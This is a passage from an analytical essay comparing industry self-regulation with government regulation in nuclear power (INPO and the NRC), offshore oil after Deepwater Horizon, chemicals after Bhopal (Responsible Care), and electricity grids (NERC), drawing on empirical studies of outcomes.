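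INPO called the discovery a defining moment for the industry and blamed it partly on the plant's attitude to safety. It told every US plant to discuss the case with its managers, assess how seriously it took safety and investigate any abnormal readings it could not explain. INPO then checked that they had done so. In 2003 it began sending specialist teams to look at leaks and corrosion in reactors of this type.

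A reactor can run normally while its lid corrodes, so the plant can still look excellent on the measures the industry cites most often.

### Fewer emergency shutdowns

Those measures improved greatly. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of what it could have produced at full power all year, a ratio called its capacity factor. By 2007 the median capacity factor was above 91%. INPO reports that a typical plant went from six automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none. The NRC counted about 530 unplanned shutdowns in 1985 and reports that the average number had fallen nearly tenfold by 2007. Plants also had to activate their safety systems about a tenth as often, and their workers received about a sixth as much radiation.

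The capacity factor mainly measures productivity, and it was already rising before INPO existed. Emergency shutdowns, or "scrams", are a better indicator of safety. In a scram, control rods move rapidly into the core to stop the nuclear reaction. Something has usually gone wrong to cause it, the sudden change puts great stress on the equipment, and a safety system could fail each time.

But a simple count of shutdowns can mislead, because a reactor that is already off cannot break down, and many reactors spent more time off after 1979. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, dealt with this by measuring the risk of an unplanned outage while a reactor was running. They used 5,349 periods of operation at 47 reactors between 1976 and 1991. In simplified notation, their model is

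h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(a + bx),

where h(t) is the risk of an unplanned outage for a reactor that has been running for time t. The term h₀(t) is a pattern common to all reactors, which earlier research had found to be most at risk just after a restart and again after a long run. The term bx adjusts for circumstances such as the time since the last refuelling. That leaves a, which measures how risky a particular reactor was in a particular period. If a falls by 0.67, the risk is multiplied by exp(−0.67), or about 0.51.

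Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91. David and colleagues included every reactor above a certain size that had opened before 1976, whatever its record, so regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the fall in the average. It could explain why the riskiest reactors improved most, while most others showed no significant change.

The two Peach Bottom reactors did not improve significantly between the first period and the last. In 1986–91 they were still about as likely to have an unplanned outage as the average reactor had been before Three Mile Island.

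Even this better measure has limits. Three Mile Island's Unit 1 had the lowest measured risk of the 47 reactors before the accident, at a quarter of the average. Unit 1 stood next to the reactor that melted and had the same owner.

### Competing explanations

Every US company that operated or was building a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so there are no non-members to compare with its members. Meanwhile, the NRC tightened its rules on training and licensing operators, stationed at least two resident inspectors at each site and set up an office to study problems at working plants. David and colleagues describe the whole effort as led by the NRC, but their method shows only when the risk fell, not who caused the fall.

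Most of the improvement came after 1985, but the timing does not show how much of it was due to INPO. Wallace says that some members challenged INPO for its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority, so its influence should have grown at about that time. In the late 1980s, the NRC also began closing plants it considered unsafe, some of them for years, which it had never done before.

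In 1988 the NRC began requiring plants to assess systematically what could go wrong and how likely it was. Research described in the UCLA Anderson Review found benefits from these assessments. That year California also began paying the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant a fixed price for its electricity, which made every breakdown expensive, and other states adopted similar schemes.

Comparing plants is more useful here, since INPO inspected all of them. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licences had taken longer to review went on to have fewer reportable safety events, after allowing for many other differences. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that government scrutiny before a plant opened helped make it safer.

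Competition may have improved safety later. From the late 1990s, about half of the country's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity on the open market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at the plants that were sold and at the others, which removes any trend common to both. The plants with new owners had fewer unplanned shutdowns and fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and lower radiation exposure among workers. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

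Hausman's explanation is that safety problems close plants, and a closed plant costs a competitive company a great deal of money. By Taylor and Wolak's figures, if a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces electricity for $15 a megawatt-hour and sells it for $55, its owner loses nearly $1 million for each day it is shut.

*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects several problems in Hausman's data and methods and finds a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect is no longer statistically significant if 2008 and 2009 are left out. Even if Hausman is right, most of the sales came around 2001, too late to explain why the risk of an outage had halved by 1991.

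The profit motive can also work against safety. Taylor and Wolak point out that the wholesale price in Texas reached $3,000 a megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. At that price the same reactor would make almost $3 million an hour, and its owner would be tempted to delay a shutdown needed for safety. Hausman accepts that the benefits of competition depend on strict regulation and on an agency that can close unsafe plants. Without such an agency, an owner could keep a dangerous reactor running and avoid the loss that is supposed to make it careful.

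### Whether INPO could manage without the NRC

Devanney argues that INPO is far more effective than the NRC, and that plants would run no worse without the NRC. In Devanney's view, INPO's inspectors are experienced operators who know where to look, while the NRC's inspectors focus on paperwork. Devanney tells of the manager of a university research reactor who planted an obvious, harmless mistake in the paperwork before each NRC inspection. The inspector would find it, the manager would apologise, and both would be satisfied. The manager worried much more about the insurer's inspectors.

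That is one anecdote from a partisan source, but people who wanted stricter regulation were unhappy with the NRC too. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, reported that 76 high-priority safety improvements were still missing from at least 62 plants. The NRC had declared some of these issues resolved as early as 1978.

The industry objected that the NRC asked for too much. In a 1994 report for an industry group, consultants claimed that the agency's rules distracted managers from the most important safety problems. The NRC partly agreed. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using risk estimates more widely, to improve its decisions and to relieve companies of unnecessary burdens.

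The people who have run INPO disagree with Devanney. Ellis described self-regulation in his slides as "not perfect and not sufficient", and INPO's 2007 report says the industry does not expect self-regulation to take over the NRC's role. INPO's threats also depend partly on the law. Losing insurance is so serious for a nuclear company partly because the Price-Anderson Act requires liability cover. A chief executive whose plant is rated 4 in front of other chief executives faces embarrassment, but also has more to fear if the NRC might close the plant.

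Devanney does not want to leave the industry to INPO either. Devanney says that the big companies control INPO and have little reason to welcome new competitors, and that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability premium. Devanney proposes competing private inspectors who answer to the insurers, as in shipping. But Congress would first have to repeal the Price-Anderson Act and pass a law fixing compensation for radiation exposure, so this scheme would need legislation as well.

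The case for INPO as an addition to the NRC is much stronger. Its inspectors can ask for more than the legal minimum, and companies may tell them things they would not tell a regulator. It is less clear whether other industries could copy it. Ellis lists some of the advantages INPO had: its members were regional companies that hardly competed, used nearly identical technology and had few secrets to protect. They had also just been through a crisis, and a respected leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, backed an ultimatum that every company must join. The Deepwater Horizon commission nevertheless recommended that the oil and gas industry set up a private safety body.

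## Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it. The accident killed 11 people, seriously injured 17 and spilled about 5 million barrels of oil, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). The National Academies are private bodies that advise the US government on science and engineering.

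President Obama appointed a national commission to investigate. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the commission faulted BP and its two main contractors: Transocean, which ran the rig, and Halliburton, which cemented the well. Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. The three companies made a series of decisions that saved time and money, often without realising how much the safety of the well depended on them.

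Before Deepwater Horizon, BP had concentrated on protecting individual workers from everyday accidents and neglected process safety, which means keeping dangerous equipment and materials under control. An explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 workers in 2005. BP still looked safe on paper, because it reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, and its drilling record in the Gulf was said to be excellent.

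### Rules from the industry's lobbyist

Before the accident, the offshore industry largely wrote its own rules. The American Petroleum Institute (API), its main trade association and lobbyist, drew up safety standards, and the Interior Department, which regulates drilling in federal waters, turned many of them into regulations. Industry officials told the commission that API's standards had increasingly become the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. Federal regulations had no meaningful requirements for testing cement and did not cover the pressure test that checks whether a well is properly sealed.

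In 1993 API published RP 75, a voluntary standard for managing safety, which many companies did not fully adopt. When the regulator tried to make safety management systems compulsory in the 2000s, API opposed the change for years.

European regulators were stricter. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring a "safety case", in which the operator has to show how it will control the hazards of a particular installation. From 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters. The work itself may have differed, but many of the same companies operated in both places, so differences between companies are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

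### What the commission proposed

The commission wanted the oil industry to set up a safety institute modelled on INPO. The institute would have its own inspectors, borrow experts from companies and start with the riskiest wells. Companies would report their audit scores to their boards and insurers. Claims Journal reported that William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

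The commission gave two examples of what can happen without that regulation. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman scrapped the programme four years later as "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies had persuaded regulators to accept a voluntary plan for storing coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

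The commission insisted that the new institute be separate from API, because the public would not trust a safety body controlled by a lobby that had opposed safety rules. According to National Geographic, API objected that the commission was casting doubt on a whole industry because of one accident, and said it was already developing a deepwater safety programme based partly on nuclear practice.

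### The Center for Offshore Safety

The industry created a safety body, the Center for Offshore Safety (COS), but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute (API). The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) notes that COS belongs to API's technical side, which works separately from API's lobbyists, and that sharing API's administration left COS more money for safety. Apart from being an industry safety body, COS has little in common with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

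| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every company that runs a nuclear plant | Optional; members account for about 60% of production |
| Inspections | Its own teams visit each plant about every two years | Accredits outside firms, which operators hire to audit them |
| Ratings | Grades from 1 to 5, which all the chief executives see | Certificates after an audit, and pooled safety figures |
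| Sanctions | Pressure from other chief executives, then suspension | No similar pressure; companies can drill without joining |
| Insurance | Grades affect premiums and coverage | Mutual insurance was only a proposal in early 2011 |
| Independence | Industry pays, but it is separate from the lobby | Members pay, and it is part of API |

COS looks bigger when measured by hours worked offshore. Its members account for about 75% of them, according to World Oil (2022). COS has also cut its fees to attract smaller companies. But it has issued only 45 certificates since 2013, to 24 companies, according to HWCG, an industry group that keeps equipment for capping damaged wells.

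In 2016 a National Academies panel suggested making COS independent of API and requiring every company working offshore to join (*Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, 2016). Charlie Williams, the director of COS, replied that non-members could already use its documents for free and that essentially every safety audit had used its methods (*Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2016). Sharing documents with non-members is a real benefit that INPO's secrecy makes harder to provide, but it puts no pressure on companies that ignore them. Neither of the panel's proposals had been adopted by 2023.

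The most important thing COS lacks may be the involvement of chief executives. Michael Morris, who ran a company with a nuclear plant, told Claims Journal that their involvement was the key to INPO's success: "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." The National Academies found that COS did not bring the industry's top executives together to pressure the laggards.

### A voluntary standard becomes compulsory

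In October 2010 the Interior Department made the American Petroleum Institute's voluntary standard compulsory. Every operator must now have a safety and environmental management system (SEMS), a documented way of finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The National Academies call this potentially the most significant safety reform after the accident.

Companies could at first use their own staff to audit their safety and environmental management systems (SEMS), as the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Managing SEMS Audits* explains. A later version of the rule required auditors from outside the company. An expert panel had advised against this in 2012 because it thought companies would take findings more seriously from their own employees. The regulator presumably chose outsiders because the public would trust them more.

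The result is close to supervised self-regulation. The American Petroleum Institute (API) writes the standard, the Center for Offshore Safety (COS) accredits the auditors, and each operator chooses and pays its own auditor. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), a federal agency created after the accident, enforces the rule that made the standard compulsory. That rule brought in the companies that had ignored the standard for 17 years.

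Requiring offshore operators to have safety and environmental management systems (SEMS) did not make all of them take the systems seriously. After the third round of audits, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) found large differences in companies' commitment. Operators have to send the agency a plan for fixing each failing, but they don't have to find out what caused it. BSEE's own analysis, *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations based on analysis*, recommends requiring them to do so.

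A bigger gap concerns contractors, who do at least 80% of the work offshore. BSEE can require a safety system only from the operator that holds the lease, whereas North Sea regulators can also require one from contractors, according to the National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023). Nine of the 11 people who died on the Deepwater Horizon worked for a contractor, Transocean.

The law has also lagged behind the industry's standards. In 2023 the federal rule still relied on the third edition of API's RP 75, although API had published a fourth.

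### Tighter rules, then looser ones

Another set of rules covers well control, which means keeping oil and gas from escaping while a crew works on a well. In 2016 BSEE tightened the requirements for well design and for blowout preventers, the heavy valves that should seal a well in an emergency, as the one at Macondo had failed to do.

The Trump administration revised the rule in 2019 to give companies more flexibility. The National Academies thought the revision removed unnecessary requirements and kept the important reforms. But under President Biden, the Interior Department (2023) said the revision had weakened some safety provisions, and the department reversed part of it. Blowout preventers again had to be able to seal a well at the highest pressure expected at the surface, with some exceptions, and companies had to start investigating equipment failures within 90 days. ENR, a construction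 trade magazine, reported that oil interests opposed the change.

Bud's Offshore Energy (2023), a blog on offshore safety, counted only three operating companies that commented on the proposal, and they largely echoed the trade associations. The blog argues that such joint positions tend to be less rigorous than those some companies would propose on their own. If so, a trade association's position can make even its safest members appear to oppose safety rules.

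In July 2026 the Interior Department merged BSEE with the bureau that leases drilling areas, undoing a separation that followed the accident. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators had warned this could harm safety oversight. A month later the department proposed easing the rules for exploratory drilling off Alaska's Arctic coast, which it described as a way to reduce unnecessary regulation (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). This was the administration's second attempt to loosen safety requirements there, according to *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (Anchondo, 2026).

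So legislation and regulation can also weaken after a disaster, but voluntary promises have done no better in this industry. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in 1989, oil companies promised significant funds for research on cleaning up spills, and the commission found that they soon forgot the promise. A regulator at least has to change its rules in public. BSEE received more than 118,000 comments before it finished the 2019 revision, according to the Interior Department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations*.

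### What the safety figures show

The Gulf had not had another blowout like Macondo by the time Issues in Science and Technology's *Ten Years Into the Gulf Research Program* reviewed its record. This is weak evidence of improvement. According to Bud's Offshore Energy, companies drilled 25,000 wells in US federal waters in the 25 years before 2010 without a death from a loss of well control. If the risk had stayed at an average of one disaster like Macondo every 25 years, there would be a 59% chance of having none in the 13 years after Macondo.

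Smaller incidents are more common, but the data on them are inconclusive too. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) reports nine losses of well control in 2013, none in 2017 and four in 2021. But crews worked far fewer hours in 2021 than in 2013, so the rate per hour of drilling and well work was almost twice as high.

Comparing these figures with those from before the accident is harder still. The commission listed 79 losses of well control in the Gulf from 1996 to 2009. Its list includes seven in the year to September 2009, but the National Academies' table, which covers all federal waters, shows only three for the same year. The two sources evidently count different things, so a fall from the commission's figures to the table's would be weak evidence that losses of well control had become less common.

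Deaths averaged one a year from 2014 to 2018, then rose to six in each of 2019 and 2020, including two in 2020 that were not work-related. Injury rates fell over the decade, but BP's record before 2010 shows why the decline is not very reassuring.

COS publishes its own figures, which also vary widely from year to year. Operators in the scheme reported four incidents of the most serious kind in 2019, 14 in 2020 and ten in 2021. This category is a poor guide to the risk of a disaster because it combines deaths and injuries with losses of well control. The maintenance figures are more informative. In 2021 operators completed an average of 89% of their planned critical maintenance, inspection and testing, but the worst completed only 72%.

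With so little to measure, the National Academies relied on expert judgement. Their committee scored the industry from 1 to 5 on 15 aspects of managing major risks. It found considerable improvement since 2010, but the industry as a whole scored only 2 or 3 on most aspects, and some companies were still at 1. The committee credited much of the improvement to safety management systems becoming compulsory, along with tighter rules on equipment, better training and more data sharing. Industry initiatives contributed to the training and data sharing, so COS probably helped, but nobody has measured by how much.

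### Why the copy was weaker

The oil industry lacked several advantages that had helped INPO. The Gulf has about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors, according to the National Academies, and no single association represents them all. Oil companies also compete for leases and guard their technology. Michael Bromwich, who headed the offshore regulator after the accident, warned the commission that inspections could expose trade secrets. Executives worried that working together on safety might lead to antitrust claims.

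These are good reasons not to copy INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from rival companies, but they don't explain why the industry put COS under its lobbying organisation or why membership is optional. The nuclear industry was fragmented before Three Mile Island too. The commission quotes a description of each company behaving like an "island unto itself".

Insurance is a better explanation. A nuclear company that leaves INPO risks losing its mutual insurance, but offshore companies had no such arrangement when they founded COS. The law also reduced what a careless operator stood to lose by capping its liability for spill damages at $75 million, although the operator still had to pay the full cost of removing the oil. Congress considered raising the cap to as much as $10 billion, but smaller companies said they could not afford the insurance, and the effort stalled. The cap did not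 apply if the operator had broken a relevant federal regulation, so stricter rules could also make carelessness more expensive.

Oil companies can cooperate when they have enough reason to. In July 2010 four of the largest committed $1 billion to equipment to contain a blown-out well, which the industry had lacked while the Macondo well was leaking. Smaller companies backed a cheaper alternative. Both schemes still exist, and the regulator accepts either as proof that a company has the response capability required for a drilling permit, so a company that pays for neither can't simply rely on those that do.

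The government could have used the same leverage for COS. It controls the oil under federal waters, and the commission pointed out that the government could require companies to join a safety institute as a condition of drilling there. By 2023 it had not done so.

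## Chemical plants after Bhopal

The American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association, made Responsible Care a condition of membership in 1989, but for years it let members assess their own compliance. Many chemical companies never joined, so researchers have been able to compare members with non-members, which was impossible with INPO.

### A code older than the disaster

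On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in the deadliest industrial accident on record. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, give a death toll of between 3,000 and 10,000. According to *History of Responsible Care® Canada*, by the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada (CIAC), about 8,000 people died within two weeks.

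Responsible Care began in Canada, shortly before Bhopal. In 1983 the Canadian government asked 12 chemical industry leaders to study how it should regulate their industry. Their report, published in February 1984, included a statement of principles that grew into Responsible Care. By the account of the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada (CIAC), 96% of its members had already signed up when the gas leaked, and its board then voted unanimously to make the programme compulsory. In 1988 the association presented the idea to its US counterpart, which adopted it the following year.

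American companies had several reasons to be interested in self-regulation. "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue," said Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson. Some insurers became reluctant to cover anything connected with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinions of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. Lenox notes elsewhere that the association also hoped to avoid costly government intervention.

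The United States may have avoided a disaster like Bhopal only by luck. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, cites an estimate that 17 American accidents between 1964 and 1989 released larger volumes of more toxic chemicals than the Bhopal leak did.

### Six codes and no inspector

Members of the US association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered topics including process safety, pollution, transport and relations with neighbours. They prescribed practices without setting targets for results. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices.

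Each year a member assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. According to Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, at first only the consultant who added up the results saw individual companies' assessments. Members had no deadline until 1996, when the board gave them until the end of 1999. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association expelled nobody, though some companies reportedly resigned under pressure to do better.

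From 1994, members could ask for an outside review. The reviewers, mostly managers from other chemical companies, checked that a company had, for example, a written plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and chose who could read it. By July 2000, only about half the members had gone through a review.

Chemical distributors, the companies that store and deliver chemicals, were much stricter with one another. Their trade association launched a similar programme in 1991. It expelled three members in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside checker, and later nine more for refusing site inspections. Nash attributes this to the distributors' suppliers. Responsible Care obliged chemical manufacturers to audit their distributors, and the distributors preferred one audit that every manufacturer would accept to several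 different ones. A manufacturer could also stop dealing with a distributor that failed. Nobody had similar power over the big manufacturers, so Responsible Care constrained their business partners more than the companies that had founded it.

### Members cleaned up no faster

King and Lenox tested whether membership reduced pollution, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. Their data ran to 1996 and covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

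Adding up pounds of pollution would have been misleading, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox therefore divided the amount of each chemical by its "reportable quantity", the size of accidental spill at which emergency rules apply:

E = Σ (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity).

The reportable quantity is one pound for a highly toxic substance such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 10 for the arsenic and 1 for the alcohol, or 11 in total. The benchmark for each plant was the estimated normal score for a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry. A company improved if its plants' scores fell relative to that benchmark from one year to the next.

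Members started out dirtier than similar companies and improved more slowly from 1990 to 1996. In a second test, which looked for changes when a company joined or left, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left, however, so this test had little power to detect a difference. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about concluding that membership slowed improvement, but they found no evidence that it sped improvement up.

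Meanwhile, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. King and Lenox estimate that non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rate rose by only about two. An association that published only its members' figures could have presented the fall in emissions as a success for the programme. One explanation King and Lenox offer for the difference is that the programme turned public attention towards the companies outside it. Members may also have counted their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

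A more serious difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those that expected trouble cutting their pollution joined for the good publicity, they would have lagged behind with or without the programme. But if companies that already planned to clean up were keener to join, the comparison would make the programme look more effective than it was.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this bias by using the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. Suppose local officials press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining would then cost Dow less, because it would have to clean up that plant anyway, and if it joined, its plant in Louisiana would enter the programme too. Only the Louisiana plant's membership would have changed. Comparing plants like this one with similar plants outside the programme removes much of the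 bias, provided Dow does not use what it learns in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

An early draft covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. In a simple comparison, members' plants released roughly 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than other plants. After the correction, the gap was only 3% to 5%, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the original difference was apparently due to the kind of company that joined.

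In the published version, from 2013, which used 3,278 plants, members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so this would cancel roughly four years of progress. But the draft's margin of error ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so the size of the harm evidently depends a good deal on the sample and the method. It is safer to conclude that membership did not reduce pollution by any useful amount, since even the most favourable end of the draft's range was a cut of only 2%.

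### What investors thought

The programme was also meant to protect the industry's reputation, and it did better at that. Barnett and King collected 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at US chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They then measured how the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations moved over the five days after each accident, compared with the movement predicted from the wider market.

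A company that had an average accident, with three or four people injured, lost about 1.4% of its market value. The table shows what happened to other companies operating in the same industry.

| Period | Average loss at other companies |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

These losses show shared reputation at work, and they seem to have almost vanished once the programme began.

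The first two figures rest on very little data. Only 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal and about 17% from the years between Bhopal and the programme, which suggests roughly four and 16 accidents. Barnett and King also tested whether investors had just forgotten about Bhopal by adding the time since the disaster to their analysis, but it explained nothing further.

A better reason to credit the programme is that the improvement depended on who had the accident. Before 1990, accidents at the association's members hurt other companies more than accidents at non-members did, but afterwards that difference disappeared. Fading memories should have reduced the harm from both kinds of accident equally. Selection is also less of a worry, since the association's members were much the same companies before and after, and the result held after correcting for the types of company that join.

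Members got no extra protection from other companies' accidents. The programme contained the damage from members' own accidents, which helped every chemical company, including those that had paid nothing. Despite this free riding, enough large companies stayed in to keep the programme going.

Barnett and King think openness explains the effect. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved its emergency advice centre. If people already know roughly what goes on inside a plant, they learn less about the others from an accident there. That is plausible, but Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated, so it remains a guess.

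So the industry's reputation recovered while its members' pollution fell no faster than anyone else's. King and Lenox had already suggested that this could happen because a trade association can protect its members by changing what people think of them, whereas fishermen can protect their catch only by protecting the fish.

This kind of success can also weaken owners' incentive to keep plants safe. In the earlier example of ten chemical plants, the owners had a reason to police one another because an accident at one plant cost each of the others $50 million. If good public relations cut that cost to almost nothing, the owners would lose that reason. But investors may have overreacted to Bhopal, in which case the plant tours only corrected a mistake. Investors would also have been right to worry less if members' plants had become less likely to explode, which is a separate question from how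 much the plants polluted.

### A better result on accidents

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) gives a much more favourable answer to that question. It covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and concludes that membership reduced accidents by 69.3%.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a slide presentation by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reports raw rates of 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants among Responsible Care members and 1.12 among non-members, counting accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants are larger and more hazardous, so a higher rate is not surprising. To allow for differences between companies that join and those that don't, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used new air-pollution rules that forced some companies to cut certain emissions.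 These companies could join Responsible Care at little extra cost, and the rules had no obvious connection with explosions or falls.

Their model implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme. That is almost four times the rate at non-members' plants, which is hard to believe even for a dirtier and more dangerous group. The estimate only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance, and they found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

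A second method matches members' plants with similar-looking plants outside the programme and gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Compared with members' actual rate, this is a fall of a little under a third. This figure is more believable, although matching cannot account for unrecorded differences between plants.

If the programme did prevent accidents without reducing pollution, the reason is probably money. As Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue, an accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent some accidents just by being more careful. Requiring the chief executive to sign an annual report may be enough to make them do so. Cutting pollution often means rebuilding part of the plant, and for many of the chemicals in the federal database, no law rewarded the effort. In terms of the earlier example, the programme may have prompted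 owners to buy the precautions that already paid for themselves, but not those that mainly benefited other people.

### Outside certification

The association responded to the criticism. Andrew King told the Tuck School of Business that, after initial resistance, it changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and set up a way to discipline members that fell short. Certification by an outside auditor became compulsory in 2005.

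Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, tested whether certification made plants safer. They used data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare how accidents changed after 2005 at members' plants and at other plants. They found no statistically significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

Serious accidents are rare, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Still, the result is disappointing for anyone who thinks external audits would make self-regulation work. The offshore oil industry's experience suggests that an auditor can confirm that a management system exists without learning whether people use it, which may explain the result.

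King was more optimistic. He, Lenox and another colleague found that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced their toxic waste. Their research, published in 2005, came too early to show what compulsory certification achieved, but the new leadership and the threat of discipline may have helped.

The industry's own account is more positive still. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* lists a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants and a 14% reduction in greenhouse gas emissions relative to output. These figures cover only members, so they have the same weakness as the 1990s emissions figures. The programme has spread, though. CIAC reports that 73 countries and 96 of the world's 100 largest chemical producers practise it.

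### The laws that applied to everyone

Congress also responded to Bhopal, passing a law in 1986 that created the Toxics Release Inventory. It covered plants with at least ten full-time employees that made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. These plants had to report how much of the chemical they released, and anyone could look up the figures, but the law set no limit on releases.

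Emissions fell steeply in the years that followed, at both members' and non-members' plants. Disclosure may have contributed, but the Clean Air Act also began requiring chemical plants to install pollution controls as good as those at the cleanest plants of their type. And because companies estimate their own releases, changes in how they counted may explain part of the fall.

In 1990 Congress told two federal agencies to write rules for preventing chemical accidents. OSHA's rule, issued in 1992, requires plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, train their workers and maintain critical equipment. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule followed in 1996 and requires plants to prepare for releases that could reach their neighbours. Both rules apply whether or not a company belongs to Responsible Care, so comparing members with non-members can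 measure only what the programme added to the rules, not how many accidents the rules prevented. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, whose results are the most favourable to the programme, still recommend using self-regulation to complement regulation.

Joining the programme may even have weakened the law's effect on members. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned OSHA inspections than non-members, and possibly gentler ones. Planned inspections are not triggered by a recent accident or complaint, so a better recent record does not explain the difference. It would make sense for OSHA to send its few inspectors elsewhere if members' plants were safer, but the evidence for that is mixed. If they were not safer, the Californian study suggests that skipping inspections does harm.

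The disclosure law also made it possible to find out that the programme was not reducing pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, like King and Lenox, used data on releases that companies had to report to the government, and the 2013 accident study used data on accidents that companies had to report to OSHA. The association's own records were members' self-assessments. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

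## Electricity grids after the blackouts of 1965 and 2003

Responsible Care always ran alongside federal safety laws, but for almost four decades no law required electricity companies in the United States to follow the rules for preventing large blackouts. The companies wrote the rules and faced no fines for breaking them until 2007. The same industry body has been in charge of the rules since 1968, which makes it easier to see what the law added.

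### Rules without penalties

After a blackout across the Northeast in 1965, the electricity companies founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). They had a more pressing reason to cooperate than a shared reputation, because most of the eastern United States and Canada forms a single electrical network, and one company's mistake can black out cities several states away.

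NERC's central rule required each part of the network to be able to lose any one line or power station without overloading the rest. After such a loss, operators had 30 minutes to prepare for the next one.

Suppose two lines each carry 600 megawatts into a city, and each can safely carry 1,000. If one fails, the other has to carry all 1,200. It overheats, sags and may touch a tree, which shuts it down too. To obey the rule, the operator must cut the combined flow to 1,000 megawatts beforehand, perhaps by running a more expensive power station inside the city. On most days neither line fails, so the company sees no benefit from the extra spending.

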